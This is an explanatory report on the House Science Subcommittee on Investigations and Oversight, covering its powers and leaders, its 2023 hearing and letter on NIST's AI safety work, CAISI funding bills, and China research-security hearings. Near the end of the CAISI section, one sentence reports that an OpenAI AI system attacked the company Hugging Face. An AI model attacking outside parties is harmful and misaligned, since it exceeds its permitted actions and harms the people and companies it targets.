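# The House Science Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight and its oversight of federal AI work, 2023 to 2026

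## What is the subcommittee, what can it do, and who has led it?

The Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight is a panel of the US House of Representatives that examines how federal science agencies spend their money and run their programmes. It is one of five subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology ("the full committee"), which has handled civilian research since 1959. The subcommittee has eight members, and Republicans have held the majority on it since they took control of the House in January 2023. Its remit includes artificial intelligence (AI) because several of the agencies it oversees fund AI research or write technical guidance on it.

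### Jurisdiction

The full committee adopts new rules for each two-year Congress. It adopted the rules for the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027) by voice vote on February 5, 2025, and the Congressional Record published them in *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025). Rule VI lists the subjects assigned to each of the other four subcommittees, and one of those lists has dozens of items. It gives Investigations and Oversight a single line, "general and special investigative authority on all matters within the jurisdiction of the Committee." The subcommittee therefore has no subject of its own, but it can investigate any subject assigned to the other four.

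This jurisdiction covers much of the government's civilian science. It includes the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, NASA, the Department of Energy's research programmes and laboratories, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also includes the weather and ocean agency NOAA and the research arms of several regulators. Other committees oversee military research.

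The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for measurement and technical standards, is the agency that matters most for AI. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. That November it became home to the AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for AI testing.

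### The division of work with Research and Technology

NIST is listed under the Subcommittee on Research and Technology, along with the National Science Foundation, the White House science office, computing, cybersecurity standards and technical standards in general. The one-line description of Investigations and Oversight does not name it. The listing matters most when someone introduces a bill, because the chair of the full committee refers each bill to the subcommittee with the matching subject or keeps it at full committee. A bill to expand or fund NIST's AI programmes would ordinarily go to Research and Technology, whose members could amend it and vote on it before it moved up. Investigations and Oversight may also amend and vote on anything the chair sends it, but it has no subject of its own, so bills would not normally go there.

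Both subcommittees can question the same officials about the same subject, because the Research and Technology Subcommittee's list of responsibilities ends with "relevant oversight". For example, if both took an interest in the AI Risk Management Framework, Research and Technology could call NIST's director to discuss whether Congress should write the framework into law and what that would cost. Investigations and Oversight could call the same director to ask how NIST had spent the money it already had. The rules don't stop either subcommittee from asking the other's questions, and the full committee can ask both sets itself.

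The Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee and the Research and Technology Subcommittee held a joint hearing on the security of open-source software on May 11, 2022. The House Science Committee's *Joint Investigations & Oversight and Research & Technology Subcommittees Hearing* (2022) lists four witnesses, including the Air Force's chief information officer. In 2025, Republican Darrell Issa and Democrat Luz Rivas, both of California, sat on both subcommittees.

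The House Science Committee's web page for the subcommittee lists the full committee's work alongside the subcommittee's, so an entry there is weak evidence that the subcommittee itself did anything. The page includes a hearing the subcommittee held in March 2025. It also includes a December 2025 item headed as an investigation by the full committee, and a September 2025 item in which "SST Leaders" (the initials are the full committee's) raised concerns about the theft of cancer research.

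### The tools, from letters to subpoenas

The mildest tool is a letter in which a chair asks an agency for documents or explanations, usually by a deadline. The agency has no enforceable duty to reply, but its officials know that a subpoena could follow. Staff briefings are also voluntary. Agency officials meet committee staff, usually in private, to explain a programme or a decision, and these meetings often settle a question before it reaches a hearing.

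The subcommittee uses hearings to question witnesses on the public record. The chair must normally announce a hearing at least a week ahead. Witnesses file written testimony 48 hours before they appear, where practicable, and then summarise it in five minutes. Members of the two parties take turns to question them for five minutes each. The chair may put witnesses under oath. Members have ten days after the hearing to send written questions, and the answers go into the record. Witnesses from outside government must disclose any federal grants or foreign government payments from the previous 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. Only two members need to be present to take testimony, so one party cannot stop a hearing by staying away.

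The subcommittee can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to review a programme. A review takes longer than a hearing but is more thorough, because GAO's auditors have a legal right of access to agency records and can spend months on the work. GAO then publishes a report, generally with recommendations, and tracks whether they are carried out.

Of these tools, only the subpoena is compulsory. Under Rule IX of the 119th Congress, the power to authorise and issue one rests with "the Chair", who must notify the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) beforehand and, where practicable, consult that member at least 24 hours ahead, but the ranking member has no veto. The Science Committee's chair could also issue subpoenas unilaterally in the previous Congress, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Table of Authorities of House and Senate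 Committees 118th Congress* (2023).

The subpoena power probably belongs to the chair of the full committee, who was Frank Lucas of Oklahoma in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) and Brian Babin of Texas in the 119th. Rule I could be read as giving the power to the subcommittee's chair as well, because it extends the committee's rules to its subcommittees and "respective Chairs". But the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) explains that House Rule XI allows a committee to delegate the power to the committee's chair, and the Science Committee's Rule IX is based on that clause.

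In principle, House Rule XI also lets a committee or subcommittee authorise a subpoena by vote, with a majority of its members present. Some House committees have rules on how their subcommittees may do this, but the Science Committee has none. A subpoena would still need the signature of the committee's chair or a member the committee has designated.

The full committee's chair must also approve any investigation in the committee's name. A subcommittee acting alone may carry out general oversight only "short of undertaking an investigation", so the subcommittee has little power to investigate if the full committee's chair objects. The subcommittee's chair needs the full committee chair's agreement on meeting dates, and an investigative report needs a majority vote of the full committee before it can be printed as a committee document.

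The chair can also order depositions, in which a member or a committee lawyer questions a witness outside a hearing. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of the House regulations for the 118th Congress, a witness could bring two lawyers but not government lawyers, so an agency official could not bring the agency's own counsel. Privileges that would protect a witness in court, such as attorney-client privilege, apply only if the chair accepts them, though the witness may appeal the chair's ruling to the committee.

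If the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, only the full House, not the chair or the committee, can authorise enforcement.

The chair's power to issue subpoenas alone was controversial when it was new. In Roll Call's *Checking the House Science Committee's New Subpoena Power* (2015), a scientist who had often volunteered to testify objected that a subpoena suggests wrongdoing and that researchers might have to defend their scientific choices in a political setting. The scientist also argued that Congress had usually limited such powers to particular committees or required wider agreement. Delegation to the chair is now the predominant practice in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate has kept more of the older limits. Its Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee lets the ranking member block a subpoena by objecting within 72 hours, after which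 the chair needs a committee vote.

### What the minority can and cannot do

The minority party has no such block in the House Science Committee, and the chair decides the timing and topics of hearings. Democrats have been in the minority since January 2023.

Minority members have some procedural rights. Once the majority has called a hearing, a majority of the minority members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. The minority gets equal time for opening statements and may attach dissenting views to an investigative report. A third of the committee's budget, after some shared salaries, pays for minority staff, travel and offices, and the ranking member may run a separate website. GAO gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's, so it is perhaps the minority's most useful way to get information that an agency would rather not release.

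Democrats cannot compel a response to their letters on their own. They could ask the full committee to vote for a subpoena at a meeting on the subject, but they would need Republican votes to win. A federal statute requires executive agencies to give information without a subpoena to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, as Gibson Dunn notes. The Science Committee has no equivalent.

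Agencies can therefore leave a minority letter unanswered with little consequence. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Investigations and Oversight (119th Congress)* page lists letters of October 16, 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, requesting replies to earlier requests that were still outstanding. Zoe Lofgren of California, the ranking member of the full committee, led the effort, so these letters too are weak evidence of what the subcommittee itself has done.

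### Leaders and membership

The table gives the leaders since 2021. The party split leaves out the leaders of the full committee, who also have seats.

| Congress | Subcommittee chair | Ranking member | Party split | Full committee chair and ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2023) | Bill Foster (D, Illinois) | Jay Obernolte (R, California) | 5 D, 2 R | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D, Texas); Frank Lucas (R, Oklahoma) |
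| 118th (2023–2025) | Jay Obernolte (R, California) | Valerie Foushee (D, North Carolina) | 5 R, 3 D (July 2024) | Frank Lucas (R, Oklahoma); Zoe Lofgren (D, California) |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Rich McCormick (R, Georgia) | Emilia Sykes (D, Ohio) | 5 R, 3 D | Brian Babin (R, Texas); Zoe Lofgren (D, California) |

Published sizes differ because the subcommittee has eight or ten members, depending on whether one counts Babin and Lofgren, who belong to every subcommittee because of their positions and may vote in all of them. The House Science Committee roster of May 2025 includes them in its headings, "Republican Members (6)" and "Democratic Members (4)", but lists only the other five Republicans and three Democrats by name. Those eight still held the ordinary seats in November 2026.

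Republicans hold five of those eight seats, a larger share than their 22 of 40 on the full committee. The rules allow a subcommittee's ratio to favour the majority more than the full committee's does, but not less.

The House Science Committee's (2024) July roster lists Obernolte as chair of Investigations and Oversight and Mike Collins of Georgia as chair of Research and Technology. Some published lists for the 118th Congress also swap the two chairs.

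Obernolte led the subcommittee's Republicans for two Congresses in a row, first as ranking member and then as chair during the two years in which NIST began its AI safety work. He was one of the few members of Congress with formal training in AI, with a master's degree in the subject from the University of California, Los Angeles. He also founded a video game company, FarSight Studios. In 2024 he chaired the House's bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with the California Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force published its recommendations on federal AI policy that December.

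Then the leadership changed almost completely. Babin took over the full committee from Lucas, who had reached the Republican limit on terms as a committee leader, according to *119th Congress*, a profile by COSSA, a lobbying group for the social sciences. Obernolte replaced Collins at Research and Technology, and so gained first claim on bills about computing and NIST. Haley Stevens of Michigan stayed on there as ranking member, which gave that panel much more continuity than Investigations and Oversight. McCormick had served on Investigations and Oversight under Obernolte, but Sykes came from Research and Technology. Of the eight ordinary members on the July 2024 roster, only McCormick still held an ordinary seat the following May.

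## How has it overseen NIST's work on AI risk and safety?

The subcommittee examined NIST's AI work most directly in public at one hearing, on October 18, 2023. Jay Obernolte chaired it jointly with Mike Collins, whose Research and Technology Subcommittee also took part, according to the House Science Committee's *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework nine months earlier. Twelve days after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency far more AI work. Most congressional action on that work came from the full committee's leaders or from members acting in their own names.

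### The October 2023 hearing

The hearing was closer to fact-finding than to an investigation. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), the hearing charter that briefed members, listed eight broad questions about methods for managing AI risk, gaps in research, the federal role and where to invest. None was about NIST's performance or spending. In the charter, staff described the way NIST wrote the framework as open, collaborative and driven by consensus. They also warned that generative AI, which produces text and images, had no standard tests.

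In the charter, staff misreported an OpenAI analysis as finding a 300,000,000% rise in the computing power used to train the most advanced models between 2012 and 2017. OpenAI had reported a 300,000-fold rise, which is about 30,000,000%.

Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, spoke for the agency. In *Testimony of Elham Tabassi*, Tabassi (2023) explained that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to every sector. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness, and gives organisations guidelines for mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST had also recruited about 1,000 volunteers to help adapt the framework to generative AI. They were working on testing before release, tracing the origin of digital content, disclosing incidents, and governance.

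Tabassi reported that organisations in the US and abroad had received the framework "exceptionally well", though this was NIST's assessment of its own work. Adoption would not show that the framework reduces harm. Tabassi also told members that NIST was stretching "limited resources", a point that dominated later debates in Congress.

The most pointed criticism of the executive branch came from Michael Kratsios, who had been the government's chief technology officer under President Trump and was now managing director of Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests AI models. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) cited a Stanford University study that found agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements in an earlier AI law and two executive orders. The White House budget office had not published the guidance it was required to give agencies on using and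 buying AI. Kratsios concluded that Congress should make agencies carry out existing law before writing more.

Kratsios wanted any new rules to vary by sector and use, with stricter testing for a medical diagnostic tool than for a film recommendation system. Scale stood to gain from this advice because, by Kratsios's account, it already tested or refined nearly all the leading language models. He suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories, with their supercomputers, could be "a natural home" for assessing the most advanced models, and did not propose NIST for that work.

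Caleb Watney, co-head of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, argued in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023) that companies neglect some of the research the public needs because it brings them little commercial return. Watney asked for federal money in four areas: understanding how models reach their outputs, defensive cybersecurity, tests of what models can do, and ways to train models without exposing private data. As an example for testing programmes to follow, Watney cited NIST's published ranking of facial recognition systems, which gives companies a reason to improve on measures they did not choose.

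Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told members that "artificial intelligence" is best understood as a marketing term (Bender, 2023, *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*). She said "automation" would be clearer because it leads people to ask who is automating what, and who answers for the result. She wanted binding rules requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system and what data trained it. The rules would also make a person or organisation accountable for every output and give people harmed by a system some recourse.

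The witnesses disagreed most sharply about which risks deserve attention. Bender called talk of AI turning on humanity "a deflection and a distraction" from harms already happening, including biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Watney was concerned that small groups might in future use advanced AI to paralyse regional electricity grids or hospital systems. Kratsios wanted the government to assess "frontier risk", meaning the dangers of the most capable models. Neither Watney nor Kratsios based these concerns on sentient machines, so Bender's objection applies less well to them than to the more speculative warnings of the time.

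Valerie Foushee, the subcommittee's ranking member, took a position between them. In *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, Foushee (2023) accepted that existential risks are legitimate subjects for research but said they should not rank above bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation. She saw a leading role for NIST in building the tools to evaluate AI systems, and asked Obernolte to look for areas where they could work together on AI oversight.

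They also differed over regulation. Bender wanted new legal duties, Kratsios wanted better use of existing ones, and Watney argued that regulators can only require what technology makes possible. NIST has no power to regulate, and Tabassi presented the framework as a resource. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, Lofgren (2023), the full committee's ranking member, thought regulation would be necessary and would probably have to depend on how people use a system. Lofgren was close to Kratsios on the form of regulation, but not on its timing.

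Haley Stevens, the ranking member of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, made the practical case for NIST in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (2023): "After all, it's very hard to regulate what you can't measure." Stevens also worried that federal agencies and most companies lacked staff who could recognise and respond to AI risks, and wanted to know how NIST would get more organisations to adopt the framework.

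### The letter of December 14, 2023

Two months later, members of both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to question how the agency would spend money on AI safety. The letter was a full-committee initiative, sent by the committee's leaders, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. Obernolte and Foushee also signed it for Investigations and Oversight, as did Collins and Stevens for Research and Technology.

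The letter concerned the new AI Safety Institute at NIST. The signatories had learned that the institute planned to pay outside organisations for AI safety research, and complained that NIST had not published a funding notice or described any competition for the money. They contrasted this with NIST's recruitment for a research consortium attached to the institute. NIST had published an open invitation to join the consortium in the Federal Register (2023), and any interested organisation could apply through a web form.

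The members then criticised the research field itself, writing that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from revision after expert criticism (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They also objected to claims made without evidence, to secrecy, and to tests that do not measure what they are meant to measure. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* summarised the main fear as funding work that did not follow good scientific practice.

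The members warned NIST against rushing. Developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", they wrote, even before anyone studied how the models behave in particular industries. Biden's order had given NIST 270 days to produce much of its guidance. The members asked for a staff briefing on the award process and on how NIST planned to use the money, but they did not propose a longer deadline or ask NIST to cancel anything.

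Days later, Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) identified the likely recipient as the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Critics objected because RAND also took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a leading funder of AI safety research. An anonymous AI policy professional asked how RAND could accept money from both the foundation and the government for the same purpose. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" for research connected with the institute. The members had wanted a competition, but the reply did not make clear whether NIST had originally planned one.

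The letter also fit poorly with some of the advice from October. Watney had urged the committee to press agencies to use their more flexible legal powers for making awards, which NIST had recently received, and to share research costs with philanthropies. The RAND affair showed why both ideas are politically difficult, since flexible awards can look like favouritism and philanthropic partners bring their own priorities.

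### Was the letter's evidence sound?

The procedural complaint was reasonable, because a public notice lets other organisations compete and lets outsiders judge the choice. The scientific evidence was weaker. As an example of poor research, the signatories cited a well-known paper on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They wrote that a second paper had "debunked" it, but the two papers are about different things.

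In the first, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 a wide range of problems in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. They judged it capable across enough fields that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

The second was *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford. Other researchers had reported that some abilities are missing in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. For example, a correct answer might be ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and earn credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability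 *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰. A steady improvement in *p* from 50% to 70% to 90% then looks like a sudden jump, because the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

They tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's older GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps largely became smooth curves. They also found that most reported jumps in a large collection of language tasks occurred under just a few scoring methods.

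None of this contradicts Bubeck and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4, and a model that improved gradually could still end up with very broad abilities. The letter seems to confuse a claim about how suddenly abilities appear with one about how capable a model is.

There were better reasons to be wary of the *Sparks* paper. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, outsiders could not rerun the experiments on the same early version of the model, and *Sparks* itself acknowledged that its approach was somewhat subjective and informal. These points support the members' complaints about secrecy and weak methods. But the paper was a company's study of its partner's product, so it provides little evidence about the outside groups that NIST might have funded to study AI safety.

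RAND's own research gives a somewhat better test of the suspicion that funders influence its work. In an interim report in October 2023, its researchers warned that language models might help someone plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the full results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a month after the letter. They asked teams to plan such attacks, some using the internet alone and others also using a language model, and had experts score the plans. The plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable. The study covers only models available in 2023 and cannot settle the question of influence by itself, but RAND did publish a finding that weakened the case for alarm.

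The signatories also wrote, incorrectly, that Executive Order 14110, Biden's order of October 30, 2023, had directed NIST to create the institute. The order told the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidelines for safe AI and develop ways to test it, but it did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The department announced the institute two days later, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. The institute would do much of the work in the order, which probably explains the mistake. Because the department created the institute itself, the institute's existence did not depend on the order, but no statute protected it.

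### Ten million dollars

There is no public account of NIST briefing the committee's staff, and no sign that it later made an award to RAND. The letter had some influence outside Congress. In February 2024, the research organisation Data & Society cited it in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* and urged NIST to build agreement on scientifically sound methods that also protect people's rights.

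Despite their doubts about AI safety research, half of the December letter's signatories later sought more money for the institute. On February 22, 2024, ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte asked the House Appropriations Committee to give it an additional $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Lofgren also signed the request, as did Democrat Ted Lieu and Republicans James Baird and Tom Kean, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The six acted as individual members, and the subcommittee took no formal part.

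The $10 million would pay for experts in testing models, a joint research centre and the consortium. Four senators, two from each party, had already made the same request in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* reported that they expected NIST to spend part of the money on joint research partnerships. Supporters of the funding therefore still wanted the institute to work with outside researchers, and the December letter had been about how it should choose them.

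Congress provided the $10 million for fiscal 2024 and the same amount for 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For 2026, at least, Congress set it as a maximum rather than a guaranteed amount.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In September 2024 Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given NIST a permanent centre for AI research and testing. The full committee approved it that month at a meeting on nine AI bills (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). More than 60 universities, companies and non-profits asked Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute before the congressional session ended, according to Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*. Congress did not, and the bill expired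 in January 2025.

President Trump revoked Biden's order that month, but the institute stayed open. In May 2025 the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of a different House panel, the select committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to expand the institute's role. They wanted the government to understand and predict China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). In June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign AI systems. He did not need Congress's consent for these changes because no law defined the institute.

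Obernolte tried again on June 18, 2026, when he introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The co-sponsors included Foushee and Brian Babin, the full committee's new chair. Obernolte and Foushee had led Investigations and Oversight at the time of the 2023 hearing. The bill would write CAISI into law and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The full committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25.

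Members agreed that CAISI should exist but disagreed on its budget. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Babin supported a higher figure and promised to settle the amount later. Lofgren would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

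A law authorising $100 million would not itself provide the money. Authorisation gives a programme legal backing and a suggested budget, but the appropriations committees decide separately what it receives. The 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, but in mid-November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft. The last full-year amount Congress had approved for CAISI was therefore $10 million.

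CAISI also seems to have reached late 2026 without a law of its own. The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363. Obernolte has also included a section on CAISI in a broader draft with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That draft would override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than a testing centre. For now, CAISI relies on NIST's general powers and its annual funding.

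Kratsios returned to the full committee on July 22, 2026, by then director of the White House science office. In 2023 he had suggested using the Energy Department's laboratories to assess frontier models. This time he told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can earn much more in private companies. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte argued that the attack made CAISI's work more urgent.

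The Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee does not appear to have held a hearing of its own on CAISI or its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The joint hearing in October 2023 took place before the institute existed, and the full committee handled both the 2026 bill and the July exchange with Kratsios.

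## What has it found about research security and China?

Research security means stopping foreign governments from stealing, exploiting or covertly steering publicly funded research. The subcommittee devoted two of its first three hearings in the 119th Congress to the subject, and part of another in June 2026. It does not appear to have published findings of its own, so what it has learned comes from its witnesses. They gave solid evidence that some universities failed to disclose Chinese funding and that US scientists often publish with colleagues at Chinese military institutions. They gave much less evidence of spying at universities, and nobody could measure how much the collaboration had helped China's armed forces.

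The subcommittee does not appear to have held its own hearing on research security and China in the 118th Congress, but the full committee held one on February 15, 2024. In October 2021, the subcommittee held a joint hearing with the Research and Technology Subcommittee. Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the witnesses. She submitted *Written Testimony* (2021) and testified again in March 2025.

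### The problem

Undisclosed support is the best-documented part of the problem. Applicants for federal grants must list their other funding and posts, partly so that agencies can spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying for work that someone else already funds. In 2024 the University of Maryland paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese corporate money in five grant proposals. The money included a gift from the telecoms company Huawei for battery research and funding from an Alibaba subsidiary for a study of crowd behaviour. Jeffrey Stoff, a former government China analyst, cited this case in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*, along with one at the University of Delaware, which agreed to pay $715,580 over a NASA-funded professor who also held a post at a Chinese university.

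Theft comes up less often in the record. The House Science Committee's *Research Security* (2025), the staff charter for a later hearing, cites charges against a former researcher at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas for allegedly stealing cancer research, and arrests of Chinese scientists accused of smuggling biological material into the United States.

To measure collaboration with China's military, Stoff searched a database for papers published between 2019 and January 2025. He found 9,398 that had both a US-based author and one at a Chinese military institution, weapons laboratory or state-owned arms company. He also found 17,630 that involved a group of civilian universities whose mission includes defence research. His total of about 27,000 seems to be the sum of the two figures, so it may count some papers twice.

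The total is a poor guide to risk. Four military medical institutions account for up to 3,715 of the papers, and Stoff accepted that some medical work, such as cancer research, may be low-risk or beneficial. He called the counts "a crude measure" and gave no figure for all US-Chinese papers to compare them with. Some of the smaller numbers are more troubling, including 308 papers with authors who named China's nuclear weapons complex as their employer or their employer's parent body, and 601 with the military's leading science university.

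### What the rules require

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on January 14, 2021. It directs agencies to collect standard disclosures of researchers' foreign posts, outside funding and conflicts of interest. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a research security programme that includes training and data safeguards.

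The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories, put some of this policy into law. It bars research funding for members of "malign" foreign talent programmes. Governments such as China's use these programmes to recruit scientists working abroad, sometimes on condition that they hide the arrangement. The Act also requires researchers to complete security training before they apply for grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) must employ a research security chief and four full-time staff, and support SECURE, a centre that helps institutions judge risks.

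These rules mostly concern disclosure. According to Stoff, only NASA and the Defense Department restricted openly published research with Chinese partners at the time of the March 2025 hearing. Researchers funded by other agencies could work with a Chinese military university if they disclosed what the grant rules required.

The government has been slow to finish the rules. The White House science office did not issue its guidelines for university security programmes until July 2024. In September 2025, cybersecurity standards and a training module on foreign travel were still pending, according to a tracking table by COGR, an association of research universities.

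### The March 2025 hearing

McCormick chaired his first hearing on March 5, 2025. According to the hearing's printed record, the House Science Committee's *Assessing the Threat to U.S. Funded Research* (2026), he called leading research institutions an "all-you-can-eat buffet" for rival countries. He wanted grant contracts to require background checks on staff.

John Sargent, who had recently retired from the Congressional Research Service, proposed the strictest policy. He argued in *Assessing the Threat to U.S. Funded Research* (Sargent, 2025) that the government should presume that scientific cooperation with China is against the national interest. Anyone proposing a joint project would have to show that it was indispensable, that no other country could be the partner, and that the United States would gain more than China. He reasoned that openness had carried little risk when few countries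 could exploit American results. The United States accounted for about 69% of the world's research and development spending in 1960, but 30% in 2022, when China accounted for 27%.

Sargent also listed four successful prosecutions from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in 2022. All four were for false statements or tax and financial reporting offences, not espionage. Stoff similarly told members that most technology transfer on campuses is not illicit, and Zuber said the China Initiative had found very little espionage at universities.

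Stoff wanted one national centre at NSF to vet all federal grants for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists normally publish. It would keep a single list of risky foreign institutions and help universities check partners. A levy of 0.1% to 0.4% on grants would pay for the checks. His other proposals were:

- to deny federal research money to institutions that work with listed Chinese organisations;
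- to suspend new grants to universities that file false claims, until they fix the problem;
- to make public universities waive any immunity from civil fraud suits;
- to require winners of NSF's main early-career award to stay in the country for a set period;
- to pass the DETERRENT Act, a bill to tighten reporting of foreign gifts and contracts.

In *Written Testimony for House Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Zuber (2025), a geophysicist who had co-chaired a national roundtable on science and security, argued for selective cooperation. She described how senior MIT officials review proposed projects with China for risks to national security, the economy and human rights. They have rejected some and changed many others. MIT also refuses postdoctoral researchers from seven Chinese universities with close defence ties. Zuber asked the government for specific warnings, lists of institutions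 to avoid and more scrutiny of who invests in university start-ups. She supported the DETERRENT Act's transparency provisions but thought the bill as a whole would effectively outlaw cooperation.

### Would tighter rules help?

Much of the disagreement was about Chinese students. Republican Pat Harrigan of North Carolina asked why US research institutions still had any Chinese nationals. Sargent replied that he had no idea and did not think they should be there. Stoff opposed a complete ban but wanted much stricter vetting in critical technologies.

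McCormick complained that universities give up to half their graduate posts to foreigners who then go home. But an NSF study that Zuber cited found that 88% of Chinese students who had earned US doctorates in science and related fields were still in the country five years later, and 81% after ten years. Stoff objected that China also recruits scientists who keep their American jobs. The figures are good evidence that the United States keeps most of the Chinese scientists it trains, but they cannot show whether knowledge goes to China while the scientists stay. Stoff had seen cases of this in government investigations but acknowledged that nobody knows how common it is.

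The witnesses also disagreed about fundamental research. A Reagan-era directive, NSDD-189, tells agencies to leave such research unrestricted unless they classify it. Zuber defended that default because published work is usually several steps from a product and because China now leads in some fields. Stoff replied that even work that looks harmless can have military uses. He had found US-funded hearing-aid researchers with ties to a Chinese naval laboratory for underwater warfare. Chinese engineers could still read published papers if joint work were banned, so a ban's value would depend on how much unpublished know-how collaborators share, which no witness measured.

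Heavy-handed enforcement can also do harm. Prosecutors charged MIT engineer Gang Chen under the China Initiative and dropped the case a year later. Zuber said Chen will no longer apply for federal grants. Stoff also preferred civil cases against universities to criminal cases against individual scientists. He and Zuber both wanted clearer guidance and named lists of risky institutions, so a compromise between them is plausible. Sargent's presumption against all cooperation would be much harder to reconcile with Zuber's approach.

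Some in Congress still want broader limits. At a July 2026 hearing of the House select committee on China, its chair, John Moolenaar, supported barring universities from using federal research money to collaborate with restricted countries, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*.

### Staff cuts as a security risk

Democrats used the March hearing to argue that the Trump administration was weakening research security. Lofgren said that NSF's security office had lost staff to dismissals and resignations, and that a hiring freeze had left the SECURE centre without a permanent director. Sykes cited a CNN report that China and Russia were trying to recruit laid-off federal employees. Zuber testified that NSF had dismissed five of the nine people working on SECURE.

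Lofgren also raised an unconfirmed report that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had gained access to NSF's data. Zuber, asked about a leak of MIT's information, said that none of it was classified but that a leak could give a rival a head start of six months to a year.

McCormick then read out a correction from committee staff, which said that nobody from DOGE had entered NSF and that the agency had reinstated 84 of 86 dismissed probationary employees and cancelled no grants. The correction described the situation in early March and did not address the wider concern about capacity. Stoff, whom Republicans often cited with approval, had warned in his written testimony that cutting research budgets would push universities towards Chinese money.

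*Agencies Report on Research Security Progress* (McKenzie, 2025) reported from the December hearing that NSF's security office had four employees, down from seven before Trump's second term. One of the four was its chief, Rebecca Keiser, who was also NSF's acting chief of staff. That left the office one person short of the legal minimum, though Keiser expected another to join the following week. No witness at either hearing identified a security breach caused by the loss of staff.

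### The December 2025 hearing

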